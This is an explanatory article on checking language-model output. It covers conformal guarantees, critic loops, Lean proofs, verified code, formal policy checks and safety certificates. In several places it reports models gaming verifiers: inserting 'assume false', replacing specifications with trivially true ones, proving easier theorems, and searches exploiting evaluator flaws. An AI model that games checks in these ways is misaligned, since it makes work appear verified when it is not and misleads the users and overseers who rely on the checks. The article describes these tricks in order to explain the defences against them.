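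### What counts as a false claim

The operator learns the calibration scores from labels, so the guarantee depends on how accurately a person or program judges which claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem holds for any consistent judge, whether a panel of experts or an automatic fact-checker. But as in testing, errors the judge misses make the results look better than they are.

Labelling thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o. Its labels agreed well with human judgements on 40 claims (an F1 score of 0.898, where 1 is perfect). Most of the disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as false, which makes the filter stricter than necessary rather than unsafe. But 40 claims are too few to rule out that GPT-4o marks false claims as correct often enough to matter at a 95% target.

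Splitting the text into claims also means that a filtered answer can be bad even when every claim left in it is true. Suppose a medical answer gives the usual dose of a drug and adds that people with kidney disease need less. If the model is less confident about the kidney warning, the filter may delete it and keep the dose. The answer still counts as a success because every remaining claim is true, but following it could harm a patient with kidney disease. For mathematics, Hittesdorf and colleagues use records of which claims depend on others. With a similar record, a system could delete the dose whenever it deletes the warning, but only if someone has recognised that the two belong together.

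### When the questions or the settings change

Exchangeability fails if users ask a different mix of questions from the one in the calibration set. For example, an operator who calibrated Gemma-3 12B on an even mix of the eight topics could promise 80% coverage. If her users then asked only about artworks, they would get about 65% with the same model and threshold. Rubashevskii and colleagues mention a proposed fix that gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new questions, but it can't help with questions unlike any in the calibration set.

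The guarantee can also lapse when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines two settings that operators often change after calibration. One is quantization, which stores the model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. The other is temperature, a number T by which the software divides every score before applying softmax. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from the other options to the leading ones.

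Suppose the scores of two options differ by 1. At T = 2, the model gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. An operator who calibrated at T = 2 might have a threshold that keeps options above 30%. If she then lowers the temperature to 0.5, the system drops the weaker option, even though the model still ranks the two in the same order. The set then misses the right answer whenever that answer is the weaker option.

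The audit covered eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four tests with fixed lists of possible answers. Doula and Mühlhäuser combined three levels of precision with four temperatures, from 0.5 to 2, into 12 configurations. They then ran the models in one of these, with 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, using the thresholds from each of the 12. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives the actual coverage on three of the tests, averaged over the models.

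| Test | Calibrated in the same configuration | Calibrated in another, average | Calibrated in another, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by subject) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the promised error rate was 10%, but the actual rate averaged 36% and reached 49% in the worst case. On the remaining test, which uses mobile phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The effect also varied by model, with average coverage on DBpedia-14 ranging from 79.5% to 94.6% when the threshold came from another configuration. An operator therefore can't correct for a change of settings with a standard adjustment.

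Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either precision or temperature is enough to cause a loss. Their main comparisons don't fully separate the two effects, because the averages include thresholds from configurations that differ in both. The audit also doesn't establish how large the losses are for leading models or for free text.

If the operator knows which configuration she will use, she can calibrate in that one. If it may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating separately in each of the 12 configurations and using the most lenient threshold. A more elaborate version uses the model's output to narrow down the plausible configurations and takes the most lenient threshold among those. Both methods restored 90% coverage in nearly all cases, but with larger sets of answers. Mixing calibration cases from all 12 configurations instead gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

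For multiple-choice questions, the operator can reuse the same labelled questions in every configuration. Free text would be more expensive, because the model writes different answers in each configuration and someone has to label the claims each time. The most lenient threshold protects only against configurations on the operator's list, and a provider may switch to one that isn't on it without telling her.

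## Letting a sound checker accept or reject

A conformal guarantee can stop holding when users ask different questions or a provider changes the model's settings. A sound checker avoids both problems because it examines each output directly. The model proposes an answer, a program tests it against the specification, and the system returns only what the program accepts. The guarantee applies to the whole system rather than to the model, so if the operator switches to a worse model, users receive fewer answers, but the ones they receive are still correct.

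A plausible explanation may sway a person or a judging model, but it also can't affect the checker's result, because the code only compares neighbouring items in a list.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo as a general design for such systems. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested it on four scheduling tasks. In one example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The system gives the model this request, along with lists of flights, restaurants and rooms, and a sample plan in the required format.

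The model writes a plan, and a format critic checks that a program can read it and that no entry is missing. Other critics then check one rule each. In the example, they found that the chosen room required a longer minimum stay and that the third day's breakfast wasn't in the data. A controller combined this feedback with the original request and the rejected plan into a new prompt, and the model tried again. The loop stops when every critic accepts the plan, or after ten rounds without an accepted plan.

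The room was called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". Pratt Institute is in New York, but no critic rejected the room, presumably because the benchmark's data list it in Myrtle Beach. A plan that passes is correct for the properties the critics check, according to the data they use.

The table gives the share of requests for which each model produced a correct plan, first in one attempt and then within ten rounds of the loop.

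| Task | GPT-4o mini, once | GPT-4o mini, loop | GPT-4o, once | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel plans (180 requests) | 2.8% | 15.0% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Routes through several cities (1,600) | 6.2% | 12.1% | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city (1,000) | 32.8% | 51.9% | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
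| Finding a time in several calendars (1,000) | 36.9% | 61.6% | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

These models are now obsolete, but the pattern is still instructive. The critics were the benchmarks' own grading code, so each model got up to ten tries at the test that determined its score. That would be unfair in a comparison of models, but it is a reasonable way to judge a system because an operator who has such critics can also run them in actual use.

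For three-quarters of the travel requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced no acceptable plan in ten rounds. People can solve all of these tasks, so a model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that a request is impossible. More rounds may not help much. If GPT-4o had an 8.3% chance of success on every travel request in each round, and the rounds were independent, it would solve 58% of requests within ten rounds. It actually solved 24%, which suggests that it couldn't solve many of the requests even with feedback.

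A critic can check less than the user wants. In the task of meeting friends, the user wants to meet as many as possible, but the critic checks only that each planned meeting is feasible. A plan to meet one friend would pass even if there were time for five.

Gundawar and colleagues also tested changes to the loop. GPT-4o mini did worse when the feedback included only the fact that a plan had failed, not why. Reporting just the first fault worked about as well as reporting all of them. Removing rejected options from later prompts raised GPT-4o's success on travel plans from 21% to 36%. Asking GPT-4o mini for several candidates in each round raised its success on calendars from 62% to 87%. An operator can try such changes freely because they affect how often the loop returns a plan, but any plan it returns must still satisfy the critics.

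People still have to make sure the critics are correct. The original grader for calendars accepted only one solution per request, although some requests had several, so it rejected good plans until Gundawar and colleagues corrected it. A critic that accepts bad plans would be worse, because it would remove the guarantee. GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics that, after small repairs, worked as well as the existing ones, but anyone who relies on such code has to verify it first.

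Corrêa and colleagues found in their planning tests that newer models make better first proposals. Other researchers have changed what the model produces. In one experiment in *SokoBench* (2026), the model only describes a box-pushing puzzle in a formal language, and a conventional planner solves it. This was considerably slower than having the model reason alone. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) has a model write a planning program and a proof that the program works for every valid task of a given kind. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody needs to check the individual plans.

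### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians can get the same kind of guarantee from a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Take the claim that 0 + n = n for every whole number n ≥ 0. Lean defines addition by two rules:

a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1.

The claim has the zero on the left, so it isn't one of these rules and needs a proof by induction. For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + n = n holds for some n, the second rule gives 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1, which equals n + 1 by assumption. Lean stores the finished proof as an expression. A small part of Lean, the kernel, determines which statement the expression proves and accepts the expression only if that statement is the theorem.

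People rarely write such expressions by hand. They use tactics, which are commands such as "try induction" or "simplify" that can run complicated code and long searches. A language model can also write the tactics. Neither the model nor the tactics need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty expression they produce. Users have to trust only the kernel and the machine that runs it, and the kernel is far smaller than the rest of Lean. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel, so a cautious user can check an important proof with a second one.

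A user also has to know what the proof assumes. Lean lets proof writers add axioms, and the command "sorry" makes it accept an unproved step, with a warning. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) allow only Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes "sorry" and a shortcut that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel. They also require the theorem's statement to match the original byte for byte, so that a model can't prove an easier theorem instead.

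### From olympiad problems to 722 manuscripts

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof drew wide attention to this method in 2024. It learned to search for Lean proofs by trial and error and was rewarded when Lean accepted a proof. After people translated the problems into Lean by hand, it solved three of the six at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and a companion program for geometry solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Seed-Prover also proved 78.1% of a collection of past olympiad problems.

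Open research problems are a harder test. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* as the first large-scale evaluation of formal proof search on such problems. The best model solved two of the 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's September 2026 set within the fixed budget. For most of these problems, a user who asked for a solution would have received nothing.

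Without a formal proof, experts have to read the argument to check it. OpenAI had a model attempt ten research problems in early 2026, and in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August it was attaching Lean proofs to its claims. Each result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* comes with a Lean proof that the model wrote after finding the argument.

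On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Readers had only the written argument for the rest.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 cases don't give an error rate, since some of the revisions may have been minor and experts hadn't had time to review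 hundreds of papers.

In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Mathematicians need that list to judge how likely the model is to solve their own problems, though it has no bearing on whether an accepted proof is valid.

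A Lean proof supports only the statement written in Lean, and a paper published with it may contain a different argument. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians could rely on the result but would still have to check the paper's reasoning.

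Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow certain algorithms must be. It published the text and a Lean version. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are examining the result, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Even if Lean's kernel accepts every step, experts still need to confirm that the formal definitions of an algorithm and its running time match those in the hypothesis.

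OpenAI made another claim that month, about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, but has not released a proof, so outsiders cannot check it yet. A committee of five physicists is studying the 1,147-page argument and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

A proof assistant also doesn't establish that a result is new or that its author has given proper credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A Lean proof of such a result can still be flawless, because the kernel checks only whether the statement follows logically.

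### Tests and proofs for program code

Programmers usually check code by running it on examples. A program meant to find the largest number in a list might set m to 0, go through the list replacing m with any larger item, and return m. A tester who tries it on a thousand lists of prices will find no errors, but on the list −3, −5 it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

A proof covers every input. The specification requires that, for every nonempty list, the result r is one of the items and at least as large as each of them. Proving this for a loop requires an invariant, a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here, a suitable invariant is that m is the largest item seen so far. A verifier checks that the invariant is true when the loop starts, that each repetition preserves it, and that it implies the specification at the end. The faulty program fails the first check because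 it starts m at 0, which might not be in the list. If m starts as the first item instead, all three checks succeed.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, pass such checks to an automatic solver. The programmer or a language model supplies the invariants. In Lean, someone has to write more of the proof explicitly. Bursuc and colleagues call writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification "vericoding". They gave nine models more than 2,000 such tasks in each language, usually with five attempts per task and the verifier's error messages after each failure.

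| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The verifier identifies the programs that meet the specification, so a user can run all nine models and reach the success rates in the last column. Bursuc and colleagues also had to stop models from bypassing the verifier. For example, a model could insert "assume false", which makes anything provable, or replace the specification with one that is always true.

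These results date from September 2025. Models have improved rapidly since then, but newer benchmarks are also harder. *VeriContest* (2026) uses about a thousand problems from programming competitions. Of the ten models evaluated that May, the strongest wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, but when given a program and asked to prove it correct, it succeeded only 13.8% of the time. When a model had to write the specification, the code and the proof itself, the best success rate was 6.8%.

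By October, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a company that verifies code for customers, had machine-checked proofs for the whole collection. Their system translates each Rust program and its specification into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks.

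This result isn't directly comparable with the 13.8%, because the earlier models had a single attempt and the newer one could revise its proofs after Lean's error messages. To separate the effect of feedback from that of a newer model, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran the benchmark's original Verus task with Opus 5.5, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so the verifier's feedback made a large difference even with the same model. The published Verus proofs may have been in the model's training data, which would have helped it, but any proof the verifier accepted would still be valid.

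A sound checker also lets an operator save money by using a cheaper model without worrying about undetected errors. When the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and Opus 5.5 tried only the ones Luna failed to prove, the two again proved all 1,325, for a recorded cost of $643 instead of $1,792. Some sessions left no cost record, so the saving is slightly overstated.

The Lean theorems are formally proved, but the guarantee for the original Rust code is weaker because it also depends on the translation, which Serbanuta and colleagues tested rather than proved correct. The translated programs gave the same results as the originals in all 19,555 test cases, which came from 105 of the problems. They also checked 658 of the translated specifications against the benchmark's test suites. For the other 349, they relied mostly on reviews by an AI agent, and some of those reviews covered only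 samples.

### Verified programs that prove very little

A high acceptance rate can mislead if the specification requires almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs included no condition on the result. For those programs, Dafny checked other properties, such as whether the program always stops, but proved nothing about the answer.

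Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification. As Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, this figure probably understates how many conditions are meaningful, because a programmer can also write a good condition directly into the program. The larger gap, between 99.1% accepted and 5.3% with any condition on the result, doesn't depend on how they classify conditions.

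Even a condition that does refer to the specification can be too weak. In one of their examples, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. The verifier therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Vempaty and colleagues built a system that requires every program to have a condition linked to a specification. A model writes the specification too. On two collections of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, most likely because the specifications didn't express what the problems required, though errors in the tests or the tools could also contribute. Bursuc and colleagues found a similar weakness when they manually checked a small sample of successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too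 weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

Verified programs therefore still need tests, which can reveal that the conditions are wrong. A user who hears that a program is "verified" should ask to see the conditions.

### Searching for a better score

Some problems have no fixed standard to meet, and the aim is to beat the best known solution. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, has a language model write small programs that construct candidate solutions. An evaluator runs each program, rejects invalid results and scores the rest. The system then shows the model some of the best programs and asks for an improved version. Kambhampati and colleagues note that FunSearch depends on this external evaluator to avoid accepting flawed solutions.

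One of FunSearch's successes was a cap set, a collection of points of which no three lie on a line. The points have eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps around so that 2 + 1 = 0. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest previously known had 496. A program can easily check the result by computing the third point on the line through each pair of points a and b, which is −(a + b), and confirming for all 130,816 pairs that this third point isn't in the set.

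That check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that one of 513 points is impossible. The same limit applies to checking results from AlphaEvolve, a more general successor from 2025. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969. Anyone can confirm the method by expanding its formulas, but showing that 47 multiplications are too few would require a different kind of proof.

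In engineering, the evaluator often measures performance on a sample. If it scores a scheduling program on last month's jobs, the score is certain for those jobs but only an estimate for next month's. A long search also tends to exploit any flaw in the evaluator, because a program that gains points through an error looks like an improvement.

### Which tasks have a checker

Fast sound checkers exist mainly for problems where a correct answer is easy to confirm once found. Finding two factors of 3,599 takes some searching, but multiplying 59 by 61 to check them takes seconds. Timetables without clashes, plans made of well-defined actions, and formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Negative claims are often harder to check. One working timetable proves that a timetable exists, but proving that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of possibilities.

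Some sound checkers need a lot of computation or fail to confirm some correct answers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys model checking, which explores the situations a plan could lead to, and reports that this becomes infeasible as plans grow longer and involve more kinds of events. The checker in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) looks for a valid derivation from one formula about cause and effect to another. If it finds none within a set number of steps, it returns nothing, even if a longer one exists. It also takes the diagram of causes as given, so a formula can pass even if the diagram is wrong.

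Many everyday requests have no sound checker. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) raises this as an objection to LLM-Modulo, since nobody can formally define a correct answer to a question about emotions or ethics. It proposes letting a language model judge such answers, which gives up the guarantee. Questions of historical fact, medical advice and legal interpretation are also hard to check, because a program would need a trustworthy record of the facts and a precise rule for applying them.

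An operator can still check parts of such an answer. For a letter to a tenant about unpaid rent, a program can add up the missed payments and check each date against the bank records, but it can't determine whether the landlord was entitled to raise the rent.

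## Turning the question into something a checker can read

A program can add up a tenant's missed payments from bank records, but the tenancy agreement isn't in a form it can process. Before a program can check an answer against a document in ordinary language, a person or a model has to write the rules, the facts and the answer in a formal language. Researchers call this step formalisation, or autoformalisation when a model does it. The checker works only on the translation, so if the translation changes the meaning, the checker may correctly prove a different statement from the one intended.

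### From a leave policy to a verdict

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses a rule about parental leave that is easy to extend into a full example. Suppose a company's handbook reads: "Full-time employees who have worked here for more than 12 months may take parental leave. Nobody else may." Let F mean that an employee works full-time, m the number of months she has worked there, and E that she is eligible. The handbook then becomes two rules:

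if F and m > 12, then E

if not (F and m > 12), then not E

An employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" A chatbot answers yes. The translation turns her question into the premises F = true and m = 18, and the chatbot's answer into the claim E = true.

The next step needs an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. It checks the rules and premises first with the claim and then with the claim's opposite. Here the premises satisfy the first rule, so E can't be false, and the verdict is "valid". The table shows this case and two others in which the chatbot also answers yes.

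| What the employee writes | Can "yes" be right? | Can "yes" be wrong? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Yes | No | Valid |
| Full-time, 8 months | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 18 months, without mentioning her hours | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |

The solver also has to check that the premises don't contradict the rules. If they did, neither the claim nor its opposite would be possible, and the solver could "prove" both.

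Now suppose the employee writes "18 weeks" instead of "18 months". She has worked there for about four months, so the right answer is no. But if the translation changes "weeks" to "months", the solver again receives the premises F = true and m = 18, and it returns "valid" for a wrong answer. The solver made no logical error, so running a second one wouldn't help.

An error in translating the rules can affect every employee. Suppose the handbook says that employees may take leave *only* if they are full-time and have worked there more than 12 months. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee leave, because they may also need a manager's approval. If the translation drops the word "only", a full-time employee with 18 months of service gets the verdict "valid" when it should be "undetermined".

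People also leave out things that other people would infer. In their 2024 roadmap, Zhang and colleagues give the example of finding a day when David, Emma and Alex can all meet. The request says that David is free on Monday or Tuesday, and a person would assume that he is busy on other days. The model's first translation left out that assumption, so the solver could have chosen Thursday, when only Alex is free.

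### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that follows this procedure. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models extract the variables and rules. A report links each rule to the sentences it came from, so that someone who knows the subject but not formal logic can review the rules.

When a chatbot answers a question, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails can have several language models independently translate the question and answer into formal logic. A solver then tests whether the translations are equivalent. If too few models agree, the verdict is "translation ambiguous". Otherwise the solver checks the answer against the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that these checks don't block anything themselves, so the customer's software has to act on the verdict.

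AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors and that the verdict is reliable only if the translation is right. It advises customers to describe each variable in detail, including its unit, so that the models convert, for example, two years into 24 months. The confidence score measures how much the models agree, and language models tend to make the same errors. If they all misread "weeks" as "months", the score is still a perfect 1.

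A "valid" verdict also covers only what the variables express. In AWS's example, a student claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may find the claim valid, although it will probably list the fake note as untranslated.

The solver is most useful when several rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax then brings their total to $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that she can't afford to go in. But the park also sells credits worth $1 each for 60 cents. Using credits lowers her discount to 25%, but if she buys 15 of them, her total falls to $35.34. The solver found this possibility and returned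 "undetermined". Two Claude models, one of them using extended reasoning, had judged the chatbot's answer correct.

### What the 99% measures

AWS's August 2025 announcement for the service, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, doesn't define the 99% figure. An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, define a similar measure, which they call soundness, as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong "valid" verdicts. This is weaker than soundness in the strict sense, which means that a checker never accepts a wrong answer.

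They tested the service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about 59 documents, and required all three translating models to agree.

| | Verdict "valid" | Any other verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

The service made ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It also failed to approve 85% of the valid answers. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

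An and colleagues concede that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report these other figures. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. But someone who receives a "valid" verdict needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong, and that depends on how many of the chatbot's answers are valid. The false acceptance rate here was 10 in 558, or 1.8%, and a third of the test answers weren't valid. If half of a chatbot's answers were invalid and the service's error rates stayed the same, about 11% of the service's approvals would be wrong.

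The advantage over a panel of three judging models was modest. The panel, which judged the answers directly and had to be unanimous, approved 366 valid answers and 30 invalid ones. So 7.6% of its approvals were wrong, but it approved more than twice as many valid answers.

The test has two other limitations. The researchers created most of the wrong answers by mechanically removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions, but real chatbots may make different mistakes. Nobody had reviewed the extracted rules, which probably made the results worse than those a careful customer would get.

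A smaller test used 62 questions and statements about Ryanair's refund policy to compare the rules before and after several hours of human review. Wrong approvals fell from 2 out of 13 to 0 out of 20. But only 18 of the test answers should have been rejected, and rejecting all 18 is still compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

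The review also found questions that no translation could settle. The policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but not whether this includes passengers who then take the flight. The airline has to decide what it means before anyone can write the rule. In an interview with Nihill in *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, Byron Cook, who leads the group, makes the broader point that people still decide what should be true.

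### Theorems that Lean accepts but nobody meant

Mathematical statements are more precise than refund policies, but models still mistranslate them. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean compiles any well-formed statement, even if it doesn't match the textbook. The researchers therefore had two language models compare each compiled statement with the original. Human experts confirmed about 96% of the translations that both models accepted.

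The best system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could look up definitions and test its drafts in Lean. The judges accepted only 131 of its 198 translations that compiled. Three human reviewers examined the other 67 and found 54 of them wrong by majority vote. So at least 27% of the statements that compiled didn't match the textbook.

Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 write more correct translations, but also led to many more of these misleading ones. Without tools, it wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. When it could revise its drafts after Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the comparison rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until the errors disappear may remove part of the statement's original meaning.

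One of the wrong translations concerns a set of square matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. The textbook says that such a set must contain the identity matrix, with the unstated assumption that the matrices have inverses. But Lean's mathematical library defines the "inverse" of any matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity.

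That translation is false, so nobody can prove it, and the failure may alert someone to the mistake. A translation that is true but trivial is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K reaches a maximum:

there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

If a model swaps the order of the two phrases, the result is:

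for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

This is true of any function, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and someone who saw only that the proof had passed might think Lean had confirmed the theorem.

Newer models make far fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each, compared with 21% of its own translations without tools. Two newer models then reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2, and classified only four as translation errors. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judge.

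These results don't give an error rate for the new models, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it assessed its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. More advanced mathematics is likely to be harder to translate, since the meaning of a statement often depends on definitions and conventions elsewhere in the text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 460 such statements and found that models had difficulty matching them to their formal versions.

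A common check is to have a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this second translation can hide errors in the first. For example, a model would probably translate the matrix condition back as "contains the inverse of each member", which matches the textbook even though Lean's definition of an inverse is different.

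Comparing several translations of the same text can reveal ambiguous wording. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. If the translations of a requirement differ in meaning, an engineer can clarify the wording before anyone writes the software.

### What a certificate proves and what it trusts

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) accepts that part of the process will remain unproved and proposes to state exactly which part. A certificate is a record that accompanies a model's output. It contains a proof that Lean can check and lists every assumption the proof relies on.

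In one example, a medical system splits a recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support for the recommendation from the documents it retrieved. But the drug's label contradicts one of the claims, that the patient's kidney function is within the range for the drug. Koomullil's system records the evidence for and against each claim, and blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. Lean checks that the system applies this rule correctly.

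The proof doesn't establish that a model split the recommendation correctly or recognised which passages contradicted which claims. Koomullil calls such inputs oracles and lists five that the method will always have to trust. The other three are whether two phrasings mean the same thing, how confident the system should be in each step of its reasoning, and whether samples are independent. Koomullil calls what Lean proves "computational verification" and doesn't attempt "semantic verification", which would mean proving that a diagnosis is correct, because that would require a formal description of the world.

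How well a formal check works depends heavily on the conditions people write for it. In Koomullil's experiment with an agent that manages files, the system checked a list of formal conditions before each action. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil inserted, well below the target of 95%, but more than the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden commands. It blocked none of the harmless actions. The proofs were all valid, but a third of the unsafe actions met every condition on the list.

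The medical example uses invented numbers, and the tests so far cover only a public set of questions and this file system. Koomullil recommends that operators measure how complete their conditions are before relying on a certificate.

### Proving that an AI system is safe in the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, take on the task that Koomullil avoids. They want AI systems that act in the world to come with a mathematical guarantee of safety, based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

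Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops after 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. If the world model assumes that people stand still, a verifier can prove that braking 1 metre away from them is enough. But on a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the person even though the proof is still correct for the world model.

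Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems, partly because conditions may change after testing. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The researchers compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better.

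The main objection is that nobody can model physical and human systems closely enough for such a proof to mean much. In the example of the drivers, a world model would have to allow for how they adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. They also admit that "harm" is hard to define formally. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research directions but notes that sound models of even physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

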